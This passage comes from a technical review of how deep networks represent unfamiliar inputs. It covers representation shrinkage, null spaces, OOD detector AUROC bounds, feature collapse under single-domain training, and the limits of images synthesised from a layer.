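Kang and colleagues started with the outputs. For any training set and loss function, the best constant answer is the one that would give the lowest average loss if the network had to ignore its input. With cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training data. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has ten equally common classes, so the best constant answer is a probability of 10% for each. With squared error, it is the average label.

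They trained networks on eight datasets: CIFAR-10, 200 classes of ImageNet, pictures of furniture, skin lesions, faces labelled by age, Amazon reviews, and two collections whose test pictures come from new subclasses of the training classes. The unfamiliar data included corrupted photographs, sketches and reviews by other customers. The more easily a separate model could distinguish the unfamiliar data from the training data, the closer the network's outputs came to the best constant answer. This was true for ResNets, VGG-style networks and the text transformer DistilBERT, and for all three loss functions they tried.

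One of those losses trains the network to predict a value and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty rose as the pictures became less familiar, so the outputs weren't simply shrinking. The researchers used no weight decay for three of the eight datasets, which suggests that the slow decay of leftover weights isn't the main cause either.

To find the cause, they looked inside a four-layer network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs). They made the digits unfamiliar by rotating them and the photographs by adding noise. They multiplied each representation φ by the next layer's weights W, then divided the average ‖Wφ‖² for unfamiliar pictures by the average for training pictures. In the later layers, this ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell more in deeper layers.

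They then took V, the set of directions that W stretches most, and calculated how much of the representation's squared length lies along them:

‖φᵀVVᵀ‖² / ‖φ‖².

This share was lower for unfamiliar pictures. Finally, they calculated what the network would output if a late representation were zero, so that only constants such as the biases determined the output. The result was close to the best constant answer.

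This mismatch between unfamiliar pictures and the later weights can compound from layer to layer. If each of five layers passed on half as much of an unfamiliar representation as of a familiar one, only 1/32 as much would remain after the fifth, while the biases would still contribute at full strength. The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

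Kang and colleagues don't report repeating the measurement on untrained networks. But depth alone is less likely to explain the falling lengths than the falling distances. A wide ReLU layer with random weights and no biases multiplies every input's length by about the same factor, regardless of the input's direction, so the ratio of lengths should stay roughly constant.

Shrinkage pulls unfamiliar inputs toward a default rather than toward the training data. The clearest evidence comes from a CIFAR-10 network that Kang and colleagues trained to predict rewards: 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is a reward of −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. No training picture has those rewards, because each has a reward of 1 for its own class. As the researchers added noise to the test pictures, the predictions moved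 toward this constant, and abstaining had the highest predicted reward more and more often. If the noisy pictures had landed on training representations, the network would have predicted a reward near 1 for some class, which is higher than the reward for abstaining.

### Directions that later weights ignore

A weight matrix's *null space* is the set of vectors it turns into zero. *Don't Forget the Nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2022), which Kang and colleagues cite, proposes "nullspace occupancy" as a mechanism for failure on unfamiliar inputs. An input occupies the null space when much of its representation lies there and so has no effect on the next layer.

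The unfamiliar picture at (0.2, 3) is an extreme case. If the next layer's weights respond only to the horizontal coordinate, the whole vertical coordinate is in their null space. Only 0.4% of the picture's squared length (0.04 of 9.04) gets through. The picture's representation is three times as long as a training cat's before the weights are applied and a fifth as long afterwards.

The same picture can therefore be far outside the training data at one layer and close to the origin at the next, so two studies that measure neighbouring layers could report opposite results and both be right. The choice of layer matters at the end of a ResNet-50, where the final linear map turns the penultimate layer's 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores. At least 1,048 independent directions in the penultimate layer have no effect on the scores, so an unfamiliar picture can be far from every training picture there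 without this showing in its scores.

Kang and colleagues proved a theorem about a more extreme case, in which a layer responds almost only to one direction of its input. The theorem covers two-class ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient descent with extremely small steps. Earlier results show that training favours the weights with the smallest overall size that still separate the classes. When the network is deeper and wider than the task requires, each weight matrix then approaches *rank one*, meaning that it responds to a single direction.

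Training pictures keep large representations in such a network, because otherwise it couldn't separate them by a sufficient margin. According to the theorem, if an unfamiliar input has only a small component along the favoured direction at even one layer, its output will be small, apart from an error term in the bound.

Kang and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs will usually miss the favoured direction, because nothing in training adjusts the network to them, but the theorem doesn't show this. A network that separates a thousand classes also needs many directions, so the rank-one picture is too simple for it. The measured networks show a milder version of that picture, with a few strongly amplified directions and many weak ones.

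### Unfamiliar inputs whose representations grow

The representations of some unfamiliar inputs did not shrink. Kang and colleagues changed the MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the network's error. These adversarial digits had larger representations than the originals at every layer measured, and the network's outputs for them were further from the best constant answer. The researchers suggest that an attack tends to align the representation with the weights, which would make it larger.

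The other exception, which involved no attacker, occurred in a network trained to predict people's ages from their faces. Blurring the photographs shrank the representations, but adding impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, made them grow and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

This case resembles the circuit board that activates a fur unit. The usual explanation is enough here because the noise has something in common with wrinkles. The researchers didn't measure whether the representations of the noisy faces landed among those of real elderly faces, as Badger's claim would require.

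### How widely unfamiliar inputs are spaced

A representation's length does not show where it lies relative to other representations. Datta and colleagues examined how representations are arranged in the 512-dimensional penultimate layer of two ResNet-18 networks. They trained one on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100, and trained the other on MNIST and tested it on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters.

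They used *persistent homology*, a way of describing the shape of a set of points at every scale at once. The method connects any two points closer than a distance ε, then slowly increases ε. At first every point is a separate group, and the groups merge until only one is left. A group's *lifetime* is the value of ε at which it merges into another. Points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line merge at ε = 1 and ε = 2, so the average lifetime is 1.5. A longer average lifetime means wider gaps between neighbours.

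For each dataset, Datta and colleagues drew 150 representations at random, calculated the average lifetime, and repeated this 50,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages were as follows.

| Network | Training pictures | Test pictures | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45–1.59 | 1.53–1.72 | 2.27–2.46 (CIFAR-100) |
| MNIST | 1.00–1.12 | 1.00–1.11 | 1.30–1.46 (EMNIST) |

Judging by the midpoints of these ranges, unfamiliar pictures were about 56% farther apart than training pictures in the CIFAR-10 network and about 30% farther apart in the MNIST network. New pictures of familiar classes were spaced almost like the training pictures.

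The groups differed much less clearly in their largest gaps. The ranges for the longest lifetime overlapped, and in the MNIST network the training pictures typically had a longer one than the unfamiliar pictures, probably because of a few outliers. The researchers also looked for loops in the arrangement of the points, but any that appeared disappeared quickly in all the datasets. They note that 150 points may be too few to detect such structure.

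The average lifetimes are evidence against the strongest version of Badger's claim in these two networks. If the penultimate layer had mapped CIFAR-100 pictures to typical training representations, the spacing between their representations should have matched that of the training pictures. The lifetimes don't fit strong shrinkage either, since pulling every unfamiliar picture toward one default vector would have narrowed the gaps. But CIFAR-100 pictures are only mildly unfamiliar to a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the results might differ for more extreme inputs.

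The lifetimes measure only the spacing among the unfamiliar pictures, so those pictures could be far outside the training clusters or scattered between them. Datta and colleagues also did not use an untrained network as a control. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so its pictures might be more widely spaced even in a network with random weights.

### What a working detector implies

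Researchers who build OOD detectors have tested the separation between familiar and unfamiliar representations on a much larger scale. A detector scores how familiar each input seems. Many detectors calculate this score from the penultimate representation, using its distance from the class means, its length, or the part of it outside the subspace occupied by familiar data. Two inputs with identical representations would get the same score, so these detectors can work only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs have different representations from training inputs.

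The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

The AUROC also limits how many unfamiliar pictures could have landed on typical familiar representations. Call that share *p*. A detector can do no better than chance on those pictures, and at best it ranks all the others correctly, so

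AUROC ≤ (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2,

which means that *p* is at most 2(1 − AUROC). With an AUROC of 90%, no more than 20% of the unfamiliar pictures can be indistinguishable from familiar ones in this way. The limit doesn't cover pictures that land on unusual training representations, such as those at the edge of a class, because a detector might flag those anyway.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared more than 20 detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that divides unfamiliar data into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near data are photographs from two other general collections, and the far data include handwritten digits, house numbers and close-ups of textures. The table gives the best AUROC any detector achieved in each category and the limit on *p* that follows from it.

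| Training data | Best AUROC, near | Limit on *p*, near | Best AUROC, far | Limit on *p*, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 19% | 93.5% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 38% | 82.9% | 34% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.7% | 33% | 93.9% | 12% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 78.2% | 44% | 96.2% | 8% |

A method called Scale, which this comparison leaves out, does a little better on the near data for the full ImageNet. In Liu and Qin's results, it averages 81.4% on the same two near datasets, which lowers the limit from 44% to 37%. It averages 96.2% on the far data, the same as in the table.

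These networks therefore probably don't send most of the far data to typical training representations. Overlap is more plausible for the near data, but a low AUROC doesn't establish it, because the detector may be using the wrong score. On the full ImageNet, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance (which measures distance from the class means relative to how much familiar data vary in each direction) reached an AUROC of only 55.4% on the near data, while other detectors reached about 78% with the same ResNet-50.

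The k-nearest-neighbour detector, KNN, comes closest to a direct test of Badger's claim. It scores a picture by the distance from its representation to the *k*-th nearest training representation, which is much like the relative distance before it is divided by the spread. In the comparison by Mondal and colleagues, KNN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 90.6% for near data and 93.0% for far data. On the full ImageNet, it was 71.1% and 90.2%. In all four cases, an unfamiliar picture was usually further from its training neighbours than a familiar test picture.

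This result shows only where the pictures end up, so it can't rule out a weaker pull along the way. A picture that began at a relative distance of 31 and ended at 3 would have moved much closer to the training data, yet a detector could still easily tell it apart from familiar pictures. Testing for a weaker pull would require the layer-by-layer comparison with an untrained control. A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the gap is large. If familiar pictures all have relative distances between 0.9 and 1.1, unfamiliar pictures at 1.2 are perfectly detectable even though they are barely further away.

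### Shorter vectors or different directions?

Liu and Qin built a detector that shows in what way the unfamiliar representations differ. It uses the fact that neural collapse aligns each class's mean with that class's weight vector in the last layer. They subtract the overall training mean μ from a picture's penultimate representation *h* and measure how well the result lines up with the weight vector *w* of the predicted class. A second term adds the sum of the absolute values in *h*, known as the L1 norm:

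score = cos(w, h − μ) ‖w‖ + α‖h‖₁.

The first term depends on direction and the second on size, and α sets the weight given to size. A representation that matched a training picture's would have the same alignment and size.

Throughout the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, familiar pictures lined up with the weights better than photographs of house numbers did. By the 50th pass through the data, well before full collapse, the detector separated the two sets with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for the usual baseline, which uses the highest class probability.

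In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, direction alone detected unfamiliar pictures with an average AUROC of 84.4%, size alone with 78.9%, and the two together with 88.6%. The representations of unfamiliar pictures therefore tended to be both misaligned and small. Size detected far data much better (AUROCs of 78% to 91%) than near data (68% to 69%), which agrees with Kang and colleagues' observation that representations shrink more as inputs become less familiar.

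In the CIFAR-10 network, however, adding size made no difference (90.5% with or without it). Liu and Qin conclude that the L1 norm does not effectively capture closeness to the origin in that network. Kang and colleagues observed shrinkage on CIFAR-10, but they used a ResNet-20 and noisy versions of familiar classes. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but they show that shrinkage in one network doesn't guarantee shrinkage in another.

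Architecture may matter even more. On the two near datasets for ImageNet, the detector from Liu and Qin averaged 90.9% with a ViT and 73.3% with Swin v2, another transformer. Both models were trained on other data before being fine-tuned on ImageNet, and for one or both, that earlier data may have included some of the supposedly new classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best kind of detector also depends on the network. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and on fine-tuned vision transformers. In VGG-13, scores based on the class outputs did well when the pictures were only slightly unfamiliar. As the pictures became less familiar, scores based on where the representation lies relative to the classes and the boundaries between them became more competitive.

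In the transformers, some of the best scores at every degree of unfamiliarity measured the part of a representation that lies outside the main directions of the familiar data. So unfamiliar pictures keep a detectable component outside those directions, even at the last layer. The transformers were much further from neural collapse than VGG-13. On a measure where 0 means that class means and weight vectors line up exactly, the transformers averaged between 0.85 and 1.27 and VGG-13 between 0.03 and 0.13, depending on the dataset.

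Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also projected the penultimate representations onto the main directions of variation in the training data before calculating the scores, so they filtered out the other directions themselves. With convolutional networks, the projection improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 of 64 comparisons. Unfamiliar pictures therefore differ from familiar ones even within those main directions. If the network had already mapped the unfamiliar pictures onto training representations, there would have been no difference for the projection to bring out.

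### A detector that adds its own projection

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) presents a detector that performs the operation Badger attributes to the network itself. It takes the last-layer representation *z* of a medical image from a pretrained vision transformer and passes it through a small autoencoder, which compresses its 384 numbers to 128 and then reconstructs them. Because the autoencoder is trained only on representations of familiar images, its output ẑ should be close to the familiar data even when *z* is not. The detector then scores the residual, *r* = *z* − ẑ, which is the part of *z* that the projection removed.

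The sum of the squared residuals would be the obvious score, but it treats all directions alike. Di Salvo and colleagues instead use

score = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where Σ is the covariance of the residuals for familiar images. This divides the squared residual in each principal direction by its usual variance. A residual of 3 in a direction where familiar images typically vary by 3 adds 1 to the score, whereas a residual of only 0.3 adds 9 if familiar images vary by 0.1 in that direction.

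The correction matters because unfamiliar images tend to stand out in directions where familiar ones hardly vary. In one comparison of tissue and cell images, less than a third of the directions held more than 90% of the variance in the familiar residuals. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar squared residual size was 1.64 times as high in the remaining directions as in these high-variance ones.

For tissue images, the detector reached an AUROC of 99.98% on far data, such as cervical cell images, and 83.4% on near data, such as tissue from other cancers and species. The plain sum of squares reached only 77.8% on the near data. For skin lesions, the detector reached only 59.2%, though the autoencoder was trained on just 1,535 familiar images.

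The high scores on tissue images rule out a complete overlap between the representations of unfamiliar and familiar images. If the transformer had already moved the unfamiliar images onto the representations of the familiar ones, the autoencoder would have had nothing extra to remove.

However, these results are weaker evidence about Badger's claim than they seem, because "familiar" means something different here. Di Salvo and colleagues used a general-purpose transformer that they had not trained on the medical images, so even the familiar tissue images may have been new to it. The transformer could have mapped both groups onto its own training representations, with tissue in one place and cervical cells in another, and the detector would still have separated them. The results are stronger evidence against extreme shrinkage, since two groups of unfamiliar images that had shrunk to the same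 default would be very hard to tell apart.

### A layer that amplifies unfamiliar inputs

In language models, the representations of unfamiliar inputs can grow. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) studied why removing certain layers from a language model can make it better at some tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and treated other subjects as unfamiliar.

To describe what a layer does to a particular kind of text, they recorded the vectors *x* entering it and the vectors *y* leaving it. They then found the matrix W that best predicts *y* from *x*, by minimising the sum of ‖Wx − y‖². The *gain* is ‖Wx‖/‖x‖, which is 2 if the matrix doubles a vector's length.

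For layer 3, the median gain was 1.22 on mathematics exam questions and 8.49 on questions about religion, where the gain for some words was above 100. By a measure of how many directions contribute substantially, the change to the vectors was spread over about 34 directions for mathematics but only one for religion. The layer's weights were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the text.

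These figures describe the fitted matrix, which only approximates the layer. Minimising squared error gives the largest outputs the most influence, so a few words with very large activations could produce a matrix that exaggerates the gain for the rest. Religion is also unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning, since Llama's original training data presumably included plenty of text about it.

Sharma and colleagues also made measurements that don't depend on the fitted matrix. From about layer 14 onwards, the vectors for different words in the same prompt were further apart for general exam questions than for mathematics problems. Removing five layers, four of them from the later part of the model, reduced this difference and raised accuracy on the exam questions from 36.7% to 44.1%, but made the model worse at the mathematics problems. Scaling down a single layer's contribution also raised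 accuracy, which reached 38.9% when the contribution was zero.

They followed the mismatch through every layer of a small transformer that they trained to continue linear functions from examples. The familiar inputs were numbers between 0 and 1 and the unfamiliar ones were numbers between −1 and 0, so the two sets differed in sign but not in size. At each layer, they compared how much the representations of the two sets varied in each direction. The mismatch grew with depth. After the first layer, the variances typically differed by a factor of about 1.16. After the last, they differed by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.14 for two halves of the familiar data.

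Part of the explanation may be that each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives. A component that the layer's weights don't act on passes through unchanged, and any component they amplify is added to the original vector. But ResNets also add earlier vectors back in, and Kang and colleagues found shrinkage in those, so this design can't be the whole explanation. The language model also doesn't amplify unfamiliar text at every layer. On the same questions about religion, layer 25 had a median gain of only 1.09.

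## When do unfamiliar inputs become indistinguishable from familiar ones?

Detectors can separate most very unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, but some networks and inputs come closer to what Badger described. Four years before Badger, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) wrote in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks* that the last convolutional layer of an ordinary convolutional network puts unfamiliar samples "very close" to familiar ones. They gave printed letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 pictures to a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The networks assigned these inputs to familiar classes with average confidences of about 86% and 91%.

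The evidence for closeness was a set of plots that reduced the representations to three dimensions, which can make distant points look close. For example, if we plotted only the horizontal coordinate of the cats and dogs in the plane, the unfamiliar picture at (0.2, 3) would look 0.8 away from the nearest cat, but the actual distance is 3.1.

Abbasi and Gagné then retrained the networks with an extra "dustbin" class made up of some of the unfamiliar pictures. The new networks put 99.96% of the remaining letters and 95.36% of the remaining CIFAR-100 pictures in that class. Since the same architectures could separate the pictures when trained to do so, any closeness in the original networks came from the ordinary training objective.

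### Feature collapse

Researchers use the term *feature collapse* when some unfamiliar inputs get the same representations as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* offers a way to rule it out. The method fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the representations of each training class and adds these up into a density, which is high where familiar representations are common. Feature collapse would make the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as it would with any detector score based on the representation. If the densities don't overlap at all, none of the unfamiliar inputs tested has the same representation as a familiar one.

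The reverse doesn't hold, as the paper notes. Suppose the familiar pictures of one class form a ring of radius 1. The Gaussian is densest at the centre of the ring, where there are no familiar pictures. An unfamiliar picture there would get the highest density, even though it is 1 unit from every familiar picture.

The paper compares three networks trained on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The density separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 71.4% in LeNet (a small early convolutional network), 89.0% in VGG-16 and 99.9% in a modified ResNet-18. The limit 2(1 − AUROC) implies that up to 57% of the clothing pictures could be indistinguishable from typical digits in LeNet, 22% in VGG-16 and 0.2% in the ResNet.

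The modifications aim to keep distances between representations in proportion to distances between inputs:

K₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K₂ d(x, x′).

The left-hand side is what prevents collapse. If K₁ were 0.1, two pictures 50 units apart would have representations at least 5 units apart. A network that reduces 784 pixels to 512 numbers can't satisfy this for every pair of inputs, so the modifications only encourage it:

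- Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so a difference between two inputs can survive even if the block ignores it.
- Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input.
- Where an ordinary ResNet reduces its grid of positions, the shortcut keeps one value from every 2 × 2 patch. The modified network averages all four.
- A "leaky" ReLU multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

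Residual connections seem to matter most. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, adding spectral normalisation raised the AUROC from 96.1% to 97.9% in a Wide-ResNet, which has residual connections, but only from 89.3% to 89.6% in VGG-16, which has none. The two architectures also differ in other ways. Badger's ResNet-50 has residual connections too, so it should be less prone to collapse than VGG-16.

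Filtering is enough to explain all of these results, without assuming that any network moves the clothing towards the digits. The networks built to discard less had less overlap.

### Training on a single kind of picture

Collapse should be more likely when all the training pictures are of one kind, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue this from information theory in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They divide a picture's features into class features, which help predict the label, and domain features, which show what kind of picture it is. Domain features don't help a colon-tissue classifier predict the label, because every training picture is a microscope slide.

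They assume that training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where x is the input, z its representation and y its label. I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the balance between them. Suppose a representation carries 3 bits about the class, enough to distinguish eight classes, and 2 bits about the domain. The total is 5 − 3β. Dropping the domain information lowers it to 3 − 3β, and the labels are as easy to predict as before. The best representation therefore has no domain information, and a picture from elsewhere loses whatever marked it as foreign.

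However, ordinary training doesn't minimise this quantity, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not happen in practice. The condition also doesn't determine what happens when a feature that never varied in training changes. A constant has zero mutual information with everything, so even a network that copied the feature straight into its representation would meet the condition. The effect of changing the feature can depend on weight decay.

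*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding a penalty on large weights. In its linear example, a training picture is *ya* + *s*, where the label *y* is 1 or −1, *a* is the direction that separates the classes and *s* is variation unrelated to the label. Giving weight to directions at right angles to *a* increases the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution gives them zero weight.

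That solution is a filter, and it produces overlap only if the rest of the picture already looks familiar, as with the blurred cat at (1, 3). The 2026 paper's theorem about distance-based detectors assumes that familiar and unfamiliar pictures nearly match along the class directions. The argument gives no reason for a handwritten digit to match colon tissue along those directions.

### How complete is the collapse?

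The 2025 experiments covered 11 datasets, including satellite images, food, playing cards and yoga poses. Yang and colleagues trained on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset and used the rest as unfamiliar pictures from the same domain. They used digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and everyday photographs as pictures from other domains. They mainly measured the false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar pictures that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones; random guessing would give a rate of 95%.

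For colon tissue, a detector based on the highest class probability had an average false-alarm rate of 53% on the other domains. The rate was 3% for chest X-rays and 96% for textures. The abstract gives 53% as the rate for MNIST digits, but the detailed results give 38%.

Much of this failure came from the detector. For kidney tissue, the false-alarm rate on other domains was 77% with the highest class probability but 4% with Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the same network's representations. Most of the foreign pictures were therefore still distinguishable from kidney tissue in those representations.

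The table shows the best average AUROC that any detector reached and the maximum share of unfamiliar pictures that this AUROC allows to be indistinguishable from typical familiar ones. DINOv2, the network trained without class labels, is a comparison because it wasn't trained on the single domain. The first three rows come from the 2025 paper and leave out its rock photographs. The last two come from the 2026 paper.

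| Network | New classes, same domain | Limit | Other domains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on one domain | 78.4% | 43% | 94.4% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, trained on one domain from scratch with a contrastive loss | 78.9% | 42% | 87.8% | 24% |
| DINOv2, not trained on the domain | 65.1% | 70% | 99.6% | 1% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained, 2026 experiments | 73.7% | 53% | 91.2% | 18% |
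| The same with DINOv2 guidance | 78.0% | 44% | 95.6% | 9% |

Most pictures from other domains remained distinguishable from familiar ones, even after training on a single domain. Overlap is much more plausible for new classes from the same domain. But DINOv2 does worst on these classes even though it was never trained to tell the familiar ones apart. A low AUROC there needn't mean that classifier training pulled the pictures together, because a new type of tissue, for example, already looks a lot like the familiar types.

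In the 2026 experiments, Yang and colleagues also calculated the *effective rank* of the representations, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. If five directions vary equally and the rest don't vary at all, the effective rank is 5. In six of eight datasets, the effective rank of the 2,048-number representations was close to the number of training classes. For colon tissue, with six training classes, it was 5.2.

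Even so, in 38 of 40 training runs, unfamiliar pictures had on average a larger share of their squared length outside the main class directions than familiar pictures did. Training evidently weakened this difference without erasing it. The effective rank also fell during training on a single domain, even when the network started as DINOv2, and false alarms tended to rise.

The guided networks in the table are a more direct test of the cause. Yang and colleagues also trained the ResNet-50 to predict the part of DINOv2's representation that doesn't separate the classes. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 runs, from 5.2 to 12.1 for colon tissue, and the false-alarm rate of Mahalanobis distance on other domains fell from 25.6% to 13.9%. The architecture was the same, so the ordinary training objective must have caused part of the loss of rank. Guidance helped much less when the network being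 trained was also a DINOv2.

The rock photographs fit this account badly. Their effective rank was about 62 times the number of classes, which makes their collapse mild, yet they were among the hardest cases in the 2025 experiments. The nearest-neighbour detector's false-alarm rate on other domains was 62% for rock photographs, compared with 13% for colon tissue. The training set has only about 1,550 rock photographs, and they vary a lot, so pictures from other domains may fall within their wide spread without any collapse.

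Badger's noise-trained network is an extreme case of single-domain training. All 10,000 images were noise, so features such as smoothness could have been irrelevant to the labels. If the network filtered out smoothness, the Tesla coil would lose much of what makes it look like a photograph, but it would still lack the exact grain that identifies any of the memorised images. Narrow training data could therefore explain why the coil became hard to recover, even if the network did not map it onto the representation of a training image.

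### Digits that a detector misses

Very simple pictures can also escape detection. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed handwritten digits to a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. A nearest-neighbour detector had a false-positive rate of 31.3%, although the digits look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-100.

They attribute this to neural collapse, which concentrates the variance in a few main directions. In this network, those directions held about 490 times as much variance as all the others together. An unfamiliar picture can therefore differ from the training pictures in a minor direction without changing the total distance much.

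Suppose a familiar picture is typically 1 unit from its nearest neighbour in the main directions and 0.05 in the minor ones. An unfamiliar picture might also be 1 unit away in the main directions but 0.5 in the minor ones. Its total distance is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, only 12% more than the familiar picture's, even though its distance in the minor directions is ten times as large.

Peng and colleagues measured the two distances separately and rescaled each by how much it varies among familiar pictures. This lowered the false-positive rate on the digits to 2.3% and raised the AUROC from 95.4% to 99.3%. Rescaling can't restore information that the network has removed, so the digits must already have been distinguishable. In the same network, a detector based on the overall size of the class scores had almost no false positives on the digits. This is consistent with shrinkage, which predicts that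 the digits produce small scores.

The problem also depends on the network. In a DenseNet-101 trained on the same photographs, the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector had a false-positive rate of 1.6% on the digits, and the correction raised it to 5.5%. In a ResNet-18, the rate was 83.5% before the correction and still 54.9% after it. Some of the ResNet-18's digits may therefore really have landed near training photographs, though its AUROC of 91.2% means that at most about 18% of them could be indistinguishable from the photographs.

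### Tighter class clusters

If neural collapse makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, forcing the classes into tighter clusters should make detection worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A penalty called CenterLoss pulled each training representation towards its class centre, and the ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 2.5 to 7.5. The average AUROC for detecting house numbers, CIFAR-100 pictures and random noise was 93.7% with the penalty and 94.8% without it.

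This is weak evidence. Ray trained the version without the penalty only once. Five runs with the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points, and the best reached 94.5%. The detector had also learned from examples of house numbers and noise, so its score reflects more than the arrangement of the representations.

In theory, tighter clusters, which Liu and Qin's detector relies on, could make unfamiliar pictures easier or harder to detect. Detection gets easier if those pictures stay where they were, but harder if the same change also compresses the directions in which unfamiliar pictures differ. Ray didn't measure how far the unfamiliar pictures moved, so the small drop in AUROC isn't evidence of mapping.

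### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar style

A picture can also be unfamiliar only in its style. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) studied stylised versions of ImageNet classes. For each connection in a layer, they multiplied the weight by the incoming activation and recorded whether the product was unusually large. They then compared how often this happened for different classes.

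In InceptionV3, a convolutional network, the stylised pictures of a class were much closer to photographs of that class than photographs of different classes were to each other. Training increased the separation between classes of photographs from 0.008 to 0.365, so it created the class patterns that the stylised pictures came close to.

But a painted penguin has a penguin's shape, and a filter that keeps the shape and drops the brushwork would put it near the photographed penguins. The figures are also averages over whole classes, and those averages may be close even if the individual pictures aren't. When Khaitan and Banerjee compared activations without the weights, they found no consistent increase in class separation with training, so the result may not carry over to representations.

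### Inputs chosen to match

Some unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar ones because someone deliberately searched for inputs that do. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that a search could produce *fooling images*, patterns that mean nothing to people but that a classifier assigns to a familiar class with very high confidence. The search constrains only the class scores, so a fooling image can still be far from the training data. In the plane, for example, the point (5, 40) gets a higher probability of "cat" than any training cat, though it is about 40 units away from all of them.

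Also in 2015, Sabour and colleagues changed the pixels of one photograph very slightly until its deep representation was close to that of an unrelated photograph. Engstrom and colleagues later did much the same at the penultimate layer, and the static-like metamers are another example of matched representations. Abbasi and Gagné's plots also show adversarially altered digits near the ordinary ones, but these plots are open to the same doubts as the plots of letters.

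The copied representations prove that an input far from the training data can have the same representation as a training input, or nearly the same one. Filtering alone makes this possible, because a search in the plane only has to bring the horizontal coordinate to 1. An unfamiliar image that nobody has adjusted will usually have a different horizontal coordinate.

ImageNet-O is a collection of natural photographs from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently put them in one of those classes. With a ResNet-50, Peng and colleagues got an AUROC of 84.0% on them from a nearest-neighbour detector, while the highest class probability gave 29.4%, far worse than guessing. So even among photographs selected this way, at most about a third could have been indistinguishable from typical familiar ones in the representations that Peng and colleagues measured. The density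 method in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reached only 59.4%, also with a ResNet-50, which on its own looks like heavy overlap.

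## What can an image synthesised from a layer tell us about the features a classifier has learned?

Measuring distances requires the training data and a large set of test inputs. Researchers who want to know what features a classifier has learned often look at synthesised images instead, such as those Badger recovered from ResNet-50. One such picture can seem to answer three different questions:

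- What did the input contain?
- What did the layer keep?
- What does the network expect, in the sense of which patterns training has made it respond to?

The dalmatian recovered from Conv4 has spots where the real dog has none. Someone who had only the layer's output and took the recovered image for a copy of the input would therefore get the dog's markings wrong.

The picture shows what the layer kept only where all the preimages agree. Suppose a layer drops the vertical coordinate of the unfamiliar picture at (0.2, 3). A search could return (0.2, 1) or (0.2, −6), since both match perfectly. If it returns (0.2, 1), the 0.2 comes from the layer and the 1 from the search, but the point alone doesn't show this. The dalmatian photograph and the picture recovered from it have nearly the same representation but different spots, so Conv4 represents the exact spot pattern weakly at best. Both pictures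 show a dog's head and nostrils, which the layer may well have kept, but two pictures are too few to establish that every other match has them.

The picture doesn't settle whether the new spots reflect what the network expects either, since the search could have produced them.

### Images that excite one unit

*Feature visualisation* is a more direct attempt to find out what a network expects. Instead of matching the representation of a photograph, it searches for an image that excites a chosen unit or class score as strongly as possible. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the usual version as a search for the image *x* that maximises

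s(x) − λR(x),

where s(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

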